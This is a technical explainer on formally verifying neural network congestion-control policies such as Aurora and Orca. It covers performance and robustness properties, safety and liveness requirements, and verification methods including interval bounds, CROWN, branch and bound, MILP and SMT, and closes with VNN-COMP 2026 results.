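# Formal performance and robustness properties for neural network controllers, and how certificates constrain learned policies

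## Learned controllers and what a certificate adds to testing

A neural network controller runs a control loop. At regular intervals, it takes in measurements of a system and outputs an action, which changes the next measurements. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes in a simulator. The resulting map from measurements to actions is called the policy. Learned policies often outperform hand-written rules on average, but they can act badly on inputs that never came up in training, and no test suite contains every input. In formal verification, an engineer writes a requirement as a mathematical statement about the policy, and a program called the verifier tries to prove that statement for every input in a given set.

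Much of this work concerns computer networking. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons. The neural networks used there are small enough for verification tools to handle, and each input has a plain meaning, such as a delay or a loss rate, so people can state what a sensible output would be. Aurora, from Jay, Rotman and colleagues' *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018), is a neural network that raises or lowers a computer's sending rate according to recent delays and losses. Pensieve, from Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh's *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (2017), is a neural network that picks the bitrate at which a video player downloads the next few seconds of video.

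### A sender, a link and a buffer

Congestion control determines how fast a computer sends data into a network. In the simplest case, a single link connects one sender to one receiver. The sender splits its data into packets, and the receiver returns an acknowledgement for each packet that arrives. The round-trip time is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. The congestion window is the maximum amount of data that the sender may have in flight, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged. The sender transmits one window of data per round trip, so throughput is approximately the window divided by the round-trip time.

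Suppose the link carries 30 megabits per second and a round trip on the empty link takes 40 milliseconds. Multiplying the two gives the bandwidth-delay product, the amount of data in flight that keeps the link busy without a queue. Here it is 1.2 million bits, or 100 packets of 1,500 bytes. A window of 50 packets leaves the link idle half the time, so utilisation, the fraction of capacity in use, is 50%. A window of 100 packets fills the link, so a window of 150 adds no throughput. The surplus 50 packets wait in the buffer, the memory in front of the link, and add 20 milliseconds of queueing delay to every round trip. If the buffer holds 100 packets, any window above 200 overflows it and packets are lost.

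A good controller therefore keeps the window close to the bandwidth-delay product. But the sender does not know the capacity of the link, the size of the buffer or how many other connections share them. It can observe only the delays and losses of its own packets, and both are ambiguous. For example, Venkat Arun points out in *"Solving" Congestion Control* that Wi-Fi routers hold small packets back to send several at once, so measured delay can fall as congestion grows.

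TCP Cubic, the default algorithm in Linux, Windows and Apple systems, relies mainly on packet loss. Under its specification, *RFC 9438* (Xu, Ha and colleagues, 2023), it cuts the window to 70% of its size after a loss, then grows it along a cubic curve that flattens near the size at which the loss occurred. A packet lost to a weak radio signal triggers the same cut as one lost to a full buffer. Learned controllers attract interest because they can use much more of a link's capacity than Cubic does. On a 30-megabit link that dropped 1% of packets at random, Jay and colleagues found that Cubic failed to fill the link while their learned controller kept utilisation high. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora reached 93% utilisation on a link with varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points above Cubic.

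### Training on average reward

Reinforcement learning trains the policy for average performance. At each step t of a simulated connection, the policy receives a state (for Aurora, statistics on latency and loss over the last few intervals) and outputs an action, and the simulator returns a numerical reward r_t. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum E[Σ γ^t r_t], where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. This reward penalizes latency and loss but sets no upper limit on either.

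An expectation weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose that in one step out of 100,000 the policy takes an action with a penalty of a hundred times the usual reward per step. The average reward falls by 0.1%, which random variation between training runs can easily hide. A state that never occurs in the simulator has no effect on the average. The network still produces an output for that state, but the output comes from parameters that training fitted to other states.

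Amir and colleagues found that copies of Aurora with nearly equal reward in training had learned rules that differed outside it. They trained several copies on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original, then used a verifier to search for inputs on which a copy failed to slow down despite packet loss. Some copies failed only when the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets delivered was at least twice the lowest. For other copies, failure depended on the absolute size of the ratios, regardless of how the highest compared with the lowest.

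Testing also covers only a sample of conditions, so it has the same weakness. Jay and colleagues tested Aurora well outside its training range, and most of the results were good. A policy trained on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second used almost all the capacity of links of up to 128 megabits per second. But Aurora did poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond, having trained at 50 to 500 milliseconds. They attribute this to packet processing in the test environment, which added about a millisecond of noise that was absent from the training simulator. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) also notes that Aurora's training starts each connection at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's bandwidth, so the policy mostly encounters light rather than heavy congestion.

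Passing every test also does not rule out rare failures. If a controller passes n independent random tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so 10,000 clean runs are compatible with three failures in every 10,000. This bound applies only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) argues that standard evaluation of reinforcement-learning agents is a highly inefficient way to detect rare, catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. According to Arun, congestion control is also difficult to test because no simulator adequately reproduces the causes of delay on real paths, and engineers working with live traffic can't observe the parts of the path that other people own. They can therefore record what the algorithm did, but not what it should have done.

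### Orca and two of its failures

Orca, which Soheil Abbasloo, Chen-Yu Yen and H. Jonathan Chao published in 2020, keeps a hand-written algorithm in the loop. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, describe its design and take it as the base for their own method, which trains a controller with a verifier's score in its reward and which they have since renamed *Canopy*. On their description, TCP Cubic does the fine-grained work of adjusting the window. Once per monitoring interval a neural network receives a short history of six statistics: average throughput, average loss rate, average queueing delay, the number of valid acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed round-trip time. It outputs a single number a between −1 and 1, and Orca sets the window W to

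W = 2^(2a) × W_Cubic,

where W_Cubic is the window that Cubic has just computed. An output of 0 leaves Cubic's window alone, 0.5 doubles it and 1 quadruples it, while −1 cuts it to a quarter. The reward divides throughput, less a penalty for loss, by delay, and any delay up to a fixed multiple of the minimum counts as the minimum. Small queues therefore cost the policy nothing.

The factor of four limits only the harm that the network can do in a single decision. Cubic continues from the window that the network has set, so repeated cuts can accumulate.

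Yang and colleagues ran Orca on hand-built traces with frequent but controlled changes in bandwidth. On one trace, Orca performed reasonably until they added random noise of up to ±5% to the measured delay. Real measurements contain such noise, for example when acknowledgements meet congestion on their way back. With the noise, Orca kept its window small even when the noisy reading was close to the minimum delay, leaving much of the link's capacity unused. It had chosen a larger window on a nearly identical input without noise. Across all the traces, the same noise lowered Orca's utilisation by up to 18%, though it helped on some traces where Orca had been doing badly.

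Orca also failed without noise. About 17 seconds into another trace, queueing delay was low and Cubic raised its window above 100. Orca repeatedly cut the window below 50, and its sending rate stayed low for a long time. By the formula above, a cut from over 100 to under 50 requires an output below −0.5, but any output below 0 was a mistake on this input. The paper also reports the opposite error, in which Orca rapidly enlarges the window when it should not, causing lasting delay and loss.

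These runs show that the failures exist, but a handful of hand-made traces cannot show how often they would affect real users. The paper attributes the failures to inputs that training had not covered, and argues that a controller trained on such inputs would have received a poor reward and corrected itself. That is plausible for inputs that come up regularly. For a very rare input, the correction would be weak, because the input contributes little to the average reward that training maximizes.

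### Properties, certificates and counterexamples

A property requires that for every input in a set X (the precondition), the policy's output lies in a set Y (the postcondition). For example, a property of a congestion controller might be that when queueing delay has stayed near zero for several intervals, the window does not shrink. Orca violated this property in the noiseless run. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A certificate is machine-checkable evidence that the property holds for every input in X, including those nobody has tested.

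Many verifiers check a property by searching for a counterexample. Amir and colleagues pose each query as a search for an input that satisfies the precondition but leads to the opposite of the desired behaviour. Their example is a toy network with two inputs and one output, and the property is that the output always exceeds 5. A test at the input (1, 3) passes because the output is 54, but the input (0, −1) gives 0, which disproves the property. If the verifier had shown that no counterexample exists, it would have proved the property.

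A verifier is sound if it certifies only true properties, and complete if it certifies every true property. Definitions differ slightly in how they treat false reports of a violation. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, whereas *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats a false report as a failure of completeness.

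Many verifiers give up completeness to save computation. The set X usually contains infinitely many inputs, and finding the exact set of outputs takes a lot of computation, so these tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose a property forbids the window to grow, and that over all inputs in X the true change lies between −6 and −1 packets. An over-approximation that runs from −8 to −0.5 proves the property because it is entirely below zero. One that runs from −9 to +2 neither proves nor disproves it, because the outputs above zero may all be impossible. If the tool reports a violation on that basis, its counterexample may be spurious, which is the word *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses for an input whose real output satisfies the requirement.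 The verifier of Yang and colleagues is sound but incomplete for this reason. Any policy it certifies has the property, but it may fail to certify some policies that also have it.

A verification algorithm can be sound while the program that implements it contains mistakes. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such mistakes using verification problems with planted counterexamples, hidden well enough that quick searches would miss them. Any verifier that certifies one of these problems is wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in several well-established tools, including Marabou, which Amir and colleagues used for their proofs. Even a correct proof usually concerns a theoretical network, while the deployed one runs with finite numerical precision in a particular computing environment. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that the guarantee may not hold for the deployed network.

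### One decision and the whole run

Even a flawless certificate of the kind described so far covers only one decision at a time. In the example of the link that holds 100 packets, the property was that the window does not shrink while queueing delay is near zero. A policy that reaches a window of 50 packets and then never changes it satisfies this property at every step, because the queue is empty. But half the link stays idle for as long as the connection lasts. The engineer wanted the window to grow eventually, which is a requirement on a sequence of decisions.

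The policy and the path it acts on form a closed loop because each window changes the queue, the queue changes the measured delay, and the measured delay is part of the next input. A proof about the loop needs a description of how the path responds. Amir and colleagues combine policy and path in a transition system, which has a set of states, a set of initial states and a relation that lists which state can follow which. The policy always gives the same output for the same state, but the path may respond in many ways, so a state can have many successors. Checking the loop therefore takes more computation, since checking several consecutive decisions is like checking one much larger neural network. Yang and colleagues don't certify sequences of actions because, they argue, modeling the computer network generally requires strong assumptions about it.

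Arun keeps those assumptions weak by describing what the path can do without assigning probabilities. In the simple version of his model, packets enter a finite queue, a link drains it at a constant rate, and a fixed delay follows. An adversary may then hold any packet for up to D more seconds, in any pattern, as long as packets stay in order. A congestion controller that provably works against this adversary also works when the delays come from Wi-Fi batching, operating-system scheduling or any mix of such causes. The proof does not cover paths that reorder packets or hold one for more than D extra seconds.

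## Writing delay, utilisation and noise requirements as formal properties

Bounded queueing delay and high utilisation are requirements on a whole connection. Agarwal, Arun and colleagues set such requirements in *Towards provably performant congestion control*, where the controller should provably achieve, over a broad set of paths, bounds on utilisation, delay, loss and the time it needs to adjust when the link's capacity changes. For example, an engineer might require queueing delay to stay below 50 milliseconds and utilisation above 90%, starting two seconds after any change in capacity.

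A verifier that has only the neural network cannot check bounds on delay or utilisation, because both also depend on the path. Engineers therefore often replace these bounds with requirements on single decisions.

### From the wish to a formula

The engineer first needs to express each requirement in quantities that can be measured. Orca's inputs include queueing delay but not utilisation. Near-zero queueing delay can stand in for low utilisation, since a link with an empty buffer may have spare capacity. The engineer then specifies that enlarging the window is wrong while the queue is long, and that shrinking it is wrong while the queue is almost empty. This requires thresholds for "long" and "almost empty". The engineer also chooses how many consecutive readings must meet a threshold, because a single reading may be a brief fluctuation.

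Yang and colleagues write such properties as φ(π, X, Y), which holds if

for every ⟨s_i, …, s_{i+k}⟩ ∈ X, a_{i+k} ∈ Y.

Here s_i is the state at step i, and a_{i+k} is the action that the policy π takes at the end of the sequence. The precondition X now contains sequences of states. Their performance property has two halves. Let d_j be the queueing delay at step j, normalized to lie between 0 and 1, and let W_i be the window that the controller sets at step i. Then:

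- if d_j ∈ [p, 1] throughout the past k steps, W_i − W_{i−1} ≤ 0;
- if d_j ∈ [0, q] throughout the past k steps, W_i − W_{i−1} ≥ 0.

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, the window must not grow after a run of delays in the top quarter of the range, and must not shrink after a run in the bottom quarter. The policy may set any window after any other history, such as recent delays of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, or delays that stay near 0.5.

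The postcondition limits Orca's window, W = 2^(2a) × W_Cubic, which depends on both Cubic's window and the neural network's output a. Suppose the previous window was 100 packets, delay is high and Cubic now proposes 105. The property then holds only if a is at most about −0.035. If Cubic has instead just cut its window to 70 after a loss, the property holds for any a up to about 0.257, so an output of 0 satisfies it here but violates it in the first case.

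As defined, X also includes every combination of the remaining inputs, such as throughput and loss rate. But when Yang and colleagues check the property, they let only the delays vary. At each step of a run, they compute a new certificate that covers every delay history in the range, with the other inputs fixed at the values observed at that step.

### Insensitivity to measurement noise

Orca's failure under small errors in measured delay calls for a property of a different shape, because no fixed set of windows is correct for every state. The permitted windows depend on what the controller would do without the noise. If W(s) is the window that the controller sets in state s, the robustness property of Yang and colleagues is

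|W(s × (1 + η)) − W(s)| ≤ ε × W(s) for every η ∈ [−μ, μ].

With the paper's values of μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, an error of up to 5% in the measured delay may change the window by at most 1%. Under Orca's formula, this means the network's output can move by only about 0.007 in either direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The formula limits noise to a percentage of the queueing delay, so the error it allows shrinks to zero as the queue empties. For a delay of 2 milliseconds, it allows an error of only 0.1 milliseconds. In Jay and colleagues' tests of Aurora, packet processing alone added about a millisecond, and the certificate does not cover an error that large when the queue is short.

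Yang and colleagues argue that robustness at each step makes small errors less likely to accumulate into arbitrarily bad performance. That seems right, but the property does not rule out accumulation, since seventy 1% increases would double the window.

### Point properties and symbolic properties

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes point properties from symbolic properties. A point property fixes a concrete input and reference action, and limits how far the controller's action may depart from the reference when the input changes slightly. Canopy's robustness property works like a point property in practice, because each check starts from the state just observed.

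Point properties cover little of the input space. In an illustration by Zangooei and colleagues, a policy has two inputs, one between 0.3 and 1.5 and the other between 1.0 and 3.5. An engineer picks three points and checks that the action stays the same when each input moves by up to 0.1. The three squares around those points make up 4% of the region, so the check would miss an unsafe input anywhere else. Covering the whole region would take 78 squares, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Someone also has to choose the points and the reference actions, because reinforcement learning doesn't start with a labelled dataset that supplies them, as supervised learning does.

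A symbolic property leaves both the input and the reference action open, and compares two runs of the same policy:

for every x ∈ X and every s with l_i ≤ s_i ≤ u_i, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

X is now a region of inputs, s is a perturbation with a lower and an upper bound on each component, f measures the change in the action, and d is the largest change the engineer will tolerate.

For robustness, every component of s may lie anywhere between −μ and μ, and f is the absolute difference, which gives

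|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d.

For monotonicity, only one input moves, and only upwards. A congestion controller should not raise its rate because loss has increased, so if s adds to the loss rate and changes nothing else, the property is

π(x + s) − π(x) ≤ d.

If the action should rise with the input, the two terms are swapped. For example, when measured throughput rises, the video controller Pensieve should not lower the chosen bitrate by more than d levels. (The paper prints the terms for this case in the opposite order, which would limit increases instead of decreases.)

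An engineer can exclude from X inputs for which the property need not hold. Zangooei and colleagues consider a policy that receives the last k bandwidth measurements and should lower its rate when bandwidth falls. If all the older measurements were rising and only the latest one dropped, an engineer may not want to require a lower rate, and can remove such histories from X with a few inequalities between the inputs. X may also include histories that never occur in practice. A proof that covers them is still valid, but a counterexample among them may be irrelevant, and the engineer then has to narrow X and try again.

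The guarantee is narrower for continuous actions. Many continuous-action policies output the mean of a probability distribution, from which the controller draws its action. The comparison then applies to the two means, so a proof limits the difference between the expected actions, but individual draws can differ by more.

Zangooei and colleagues class earlier verification work on networking policies, including the tool whiRL, as limited to point properties, but one of whiRL's requirements for Aurora covers every packet-loss rate from 50% upwards. That requirement specifies the correct response in advance, which is to slow down. An engineer who knows the right response for a whole region can check it on a single run of the policy. Comparing two runs helps when the right action is unknown and the engineer knows only the direction or size of a change. However, the comparison does not test whether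 either action is correct, so a policy that doubles its rate at every step, whatever its inputs, counts as perfectly robust and perfectly monotone.

### Safety and liveness

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, which Amir and colleagues later extended. The paper divides requirements into two classes that are standard in formal verification.

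A safety property requires that no run from an initial state reaches a state the engineer has marked as bad. A liveness property requires that every endless run eventually reaches a state marked as good. To find a run that violates a liveness property, whiRL searches for a loop, a sequence of states that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one and can therefore repeat indefinitely. This search misses endless runs that never revisit a state.

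In whiRL's version of Aurora, the network receives three statistics for each of the last ten intervals. The latency ratio is the current latency divided by the lowest latency so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive. The latency gradient shows whether latency is rising or falling. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Eliyahu and colleagues state four requirements, all for the case where every latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01 and every gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01, so there is almost no queue.

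| Requirement | Sending ratios | Type | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all equal to 1 (no loss) | liveness | the rate stays the same for ever |
| 2 | all equal to 1 (no loss) | liveness | the rate never rises |
| 3 | all at least 2 (heavy loss) | safety | a single decision fails to lower the rate |
| 4 | all at least 2 (heavy loss) | liveness | the rate never falls |

Requirements 3 and 4 apply to the same inputs. Heavy loss with almost no delay suggests a link with a very small buffer, where the sender should slow down. Requirement 3 says it must do so at every decision, while requirement 4 only requires it to slow down eventually, so a policy that meets requirement 3 also meets requirement 4. Requirement 2 covers the original goal of keeping the link busy by requiring the sender to try a higher rate at some point if conditions stay excellent.

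What these requirements test depends on their constants as well as their logic. A sending ratio of 2 means that half the packets are lost. At 40% loss the ratio is about 1.67, so a policy that ignores such loss can still satisfy requirement 3. On a path with a minimum latency of 50 milliseconds, a latency ratio of 1.01 allows only half a millisecond of extra delay, and if one interval in ten is slower than that, none of the four requirements covers the history. Eliyahu and colleagues concede that their choice of constants is "fairly ad hoc". They suggest that future tools could instead work out the range of inputs for which a requirement holds.

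They also define bounded liveness, which sets a deadline. A run of k steps violates it if no state from step l onwards is good. They needed this for Pensieve, whose inputs include the number of video segments remaining. That number falls with each segment, so no state recurs and a search for loops would find none.

A limit on queueing delay is a safety requirement. Keeping the link busy is partly a liveness requirement, because a sender that starts with a small window must eventually enlarge it. Canopy's performance property omits this liveness part, since a single wrong decision can violate either half of the property, which makes both halves safety properties.

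### A window that never changes

A controller that keeps its window at 100 packets forever satisfies both halves of the performance property, because the change W_i − W_{i−1} is always zero. This holds for every choice of p, q and k, so stricter thresholds would not exclude it. The controller also satisfies the robustness property, because noise has no effect on its window. Orca's network could not hold the window exactly constant, because Cubic's proposal is not among its inputs, but a controller that sets the window directly could.

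Suppose that the minimum round trip is 50 milliseconds and the link carries 1 packet per millisecond. The bandwidth-delay product is then 50 packets, and the surplus 50 add 50 milliseconds of queueing delay. In general, as long as the window is large enough to fill the link and the buffer can hold the surplus,

queueing delay = W / C − R_min,

where C is the capacity and R_min is the minimum round trip. If the capacity halves to 0.5 packets per millisecond, the delay becomes 100 / 0.5 − 50 = 150 milliseconds, and it stays there for ever. At a tenth of the original capacity it is 950 milliseconds. The formula has no upper limit as C falls, so the performance property does not imply any bound on queueing delay. If the buffer is too small to hold the queue, the controller loses packets instead, and the property does not limit loss either.

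A fixed window of 10 packets fails in the opposite way. It sends 10 packets per 50-millisecond round trip, or 0.2 packets per millisecond, so it only ever uses 20% of the original link. If the capacity rises tenfold, utilisation falls to 2%.

Two lemmas by Agarwal and colleagues show that choosing a better fixed window would not solve the problem, because a controller has to vary its window to find out whether it is underusing the link or building a queue. Under the first lemma, a sender risks arbitrarily low utilisation unless it tries higher rates until delay or loss increases. If it transmits 10 megabytes per second and its round trips never lengthen, the capacity could be 10 megabytes per second or 1,500. The second lemma concerns delay. If a window of 10 megabytes always gives a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the sender cannot tell how much of that time comes from distance and how much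 from queueing. It can find out by halving the window. If the round trip stays at 100 milliseconds, there was no queue, and if it drops to 50, at least half of the original time was queueing.

The performance property permits some behaviour that the engineer wanted to exclude, and the second lemma shows that it can also prohibit behaviour that the engineer needs. Controllers estimate queueing delay by subtracting the shortest round-trip time so far from the current one. If a queue has existed since the connection began, the estimate is close to zero, and the low-delay half of the property prohibits the cut that would expose the queue. A policy that obeyed the property would have to lengthen the queue until the measured delay left the range [0, q] before making that cut.

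### Narrowing the gap

The simplest repair is to require a minimum change. With a margin m, the two halves become W_i ≤ (1 − m) × W_{i−1} when delay is high and W_i ≥ (1 + m) × W_{i−1} when it is low. Both still fit the form φ(π, X, Y), and a fixed window violates both. Suppose that high delay means 75 milliseconds of queueing or more, and that the queue settles before each new decision. On the link with halved capacity, a 5% margin brings the window from 100 packets to below the 62.5-packet threshold in 10 decisions. A 0.1% margin would take 470 decisions. On the original link, a window that starts at 10 packets and grows by 5% per decision fills the link after 33.

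One drawback of the margin is that it forces the controller to leave a window of exactly 50 packets, which is the best possible outcome because it fills the original link without any queue. But the sender cannot distinguish this state from an underused link, so it has to probe from time to time anyway. A more serious weakness is that the property does not constrain intermediate delays. A policy could repeatedly climb to a full link and a moderate queue, then cut its window to 10 packets in one decision, without ever violating the property.

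Yang and colleagues pair the property with Orca's ordinary reward. All fixed windows do equally well on the property but earn different rewards. If we take delay as the full round trip and ignore the allowance for small queues, throughput divided by delay on the original link is five times as high for a window of 50 packets as for one of 10, and twice as high as for one of 100. Training should therefore steer the policy away from the degenerate solutions. However, the reward is an average over the training links, so on any other link the certificate still guarantees only the property itself. The property and the reward can also conflict. In their experiments, more weight on the property reduced delay but also utilisation.

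Temporal properties, which constrain sequences of decisions, address the problem more directly. A window of 10 packets that never grows violates whiRL's requirement 2, because the sender fails to respond to conditions that stay excellent for ever. The window of 100 packets violates none of the four requirements, because they all assume a latency ratio of at most 1.01, and its ratio is 2 on the original link and 4 after the capacity halves. An engineer would have to add another requirement, for example that the window must eventually shrink if the latency ratio stays above 1.5. That requirement would set no deadline, and a reduction of a single packet would satisfy it. A bounded liveness property would add the deadline. To prove that delay returns below 50 milliseconds, a verifier also needs a model of how the queue responds to the window, such as those that Agarwal and colleagues use.

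Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a network with constant output trivially satisfies robustness and monotonicity. They reply that such properties are safety checks for policies that already earn high rewards in training, where a violation often points to a defect such as overfitting. This is a good answer when the whole policy is a fixed window, since no one would deploy a controller that uses 20% of every link. It is less convincing for a policy that performs well on its training links and gets stuck only after an unusual history, which the training reward would not reveal. Orca came close to this when it kept its window small under noisy delay readings. Holding a small window steady at low delay does not violate the performance property, so checking that property alone could miss this failure.

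## Checking one decision of a trained network

Once an engineer has written a property, a verifier has to decide whether a particular trained network satisfies it. Each layer of a typical policy network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLUs make verification hard because each one has two modes, which gives a network with N ReLUs up to 2^N combinations of modes.

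A toy controller is enough to compare the main methods. It receives the two latest queueing delays, x₁ and x₂, normalized to lie between 0 and 1, and computes Orca's action a as

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a = 0.1 − h₁ + h₂.

Suppose a property requires the window to be at most 75% of the window Cubic proposes when both delays are between 0.75 and 1. Under Orca's formula, W = 2^(2a) × W_Cubic, this means a ≤ −0.2075. The largest value a takes on these inputs is −0.4, so the property holds, but a verifier still has to prove it.

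### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. It describes the inputs as a box with centre c and half-width e. A layer z = Mx + b maps this box into one with centre Mc + b and half-width |M|e, where |M| contains the absolute values of the entries of M. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval.

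In the toy controller, c is (0.875, 0.875) and e is (0.125, 0.125). The inputs to the two ReLUs are centred at 0.75 and 0 with half-widths of 0.25, so they range from 0.5 to 1 and from −0.25 to 0.25. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.25]. The output a therefore lies between −0.9 and −0.15. This proves the window is at most 81% of Cubic's, but the property requires at most 75%, so the result is inconclusive.

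To reach −0.15, the network would need h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.25 on the same input. The first requires both delays to be 0.75, while the second requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.75. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. However, the method is very fast, and Canopy uses it to compute certificates during training.

Intervals perform much worse on properties that compare two runs of the same policy. In the simplest case, the policy is a single ReLU and the perturbation is zero, so the difference between the runs is

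y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], each term lies in [0, 1], and interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for y. Cutting the range into five pieces narrows the result to ±0.2 on each piece. Proving that y stays within ±0.05 takes 20 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves that y is exactly 0. The number also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At 20 pieces per input, a policy with nine inputs would need 512 billion boxes.

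### Linear bounds

A verifier can avoid much of this error by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) equals x, so x is both the lower and upper bound for each term. The bound on y is then x − x = 0, which is exact and needs only one piece.

CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with a linear expression. Let l and u be the smallest and largest possible inputs to a ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU has no effect and CROWN replaces it with z. If u ≤ 0, CROWN replaces it with 0. If the range includes both signs, CROWN needs two straight lines:

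αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier uses the upper line for each ReLU with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each ReLU with a negative one. This gives a linear function of the network's inputs. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the extreme value of a linear function on a box is easy to compute, because each input takes its lower or upper limit depending on the sign of its coefficient.

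In the toy controller, only h₂ has an input of uncertain sign, and its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.125. Substituting it gives

a ≤ 1.225 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂.

The right-hand side is largest when both delays are 0.75, where it equals −0.275. This is below −0.2075, so linear bounds prove the property that interval bounds could not prove.

The slope α of the lower line also affects how tight the bound is. If x ranges over [−1, 1] in the example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of ±1, no tighter than interval arithmetic, while a slope of 0.5 gives ±0.5. α-CROWN, an extension of the algorithm, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

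### Branch and bound

Suppose the engineer now wants the window to be at most 60% of Cubic's, which requires a ≤ −0.368. The toy controller satisfies this too, but the linear bound of −0.275 is too loose to prove it. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here, the verifier can split on whether x₁ exceeds x₂. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and a = 1.1 − x₁ − x₂. If x₁ > x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and a = 1.1 − 2x₂. The maximum is −0.4 in both cases, so the stricter property holds. If either case had been inconclusive, the verifier would have split it again.

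Splitting on the modes of the ReLUs eventually settles every question about a ReLU network, because the number of combinations of modes is finite. A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. Within each piece, the input to each ReLU has a narrower range, so the lines fit more closely and more ReLUs stay in one mode. Splitting the inputs works best when the network has few.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds with both kinds of splitting. According to Li and colleagues, it can process tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously on a graphics processor (GPU), so it can afford fairly loose bounds on each piece.

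### Exact encodings

Another approach is to describe the network exactly as a system of constraints and have a solver search for a counterexample. A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU with input z and output h, it contains a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

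The constraints force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. A general-purpose optimizer such as Gurobi then searches for values that satisfy these constraints, the precondition, and the negation of the postcondition.

Gurobi also uses branch and bound. It first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which allows h to rise as far as CROWN's upper line, and then fixes the δ variables one at a time. Each step takes longer than in α,β-CROWN because Gurobi solves a linear program covering the whole network. Engineers usually run a fast bounding method beforehand to find ReLUs that stay in one mode, since these need no δ.

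Marabou is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, measures how far they are from satisfying the ReLU constraints, and tries to reduce that error to zero. When it cannot, it splits a ReLU into its two modes. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records combinations of modes that led to a contradiction to avoid trying them again.

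Given enough time and exact arithmetic, these methods are sound and complete for ReLU networks. But the problem is NP-complete, and their running time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### What the verdicts mean

A verifier returns "safe" if it proves the property, "unsafe" if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it does neither, usually because it ran out of time.

An engineer can easily check an unsafe verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A safe verdict usually comes without evidence that a second program could check, so the engineer has to trust the verifier, and the verdict is not yet, strictly speaking, a certificate. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) state a long-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof with every safe verdict.

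The competition runs all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If tools disagree, a claim that the property is false counts as correct only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 24 sets of problems in its main track, up from 8 teams and 16 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

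The table gives results for five of the 13 tools on the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track. Marabou did not compete.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers wrong or lacking a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

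The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that the organizers use as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to find a proof using linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that counterexamples are often easy to find, while most proofs need branch and bound. Part of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

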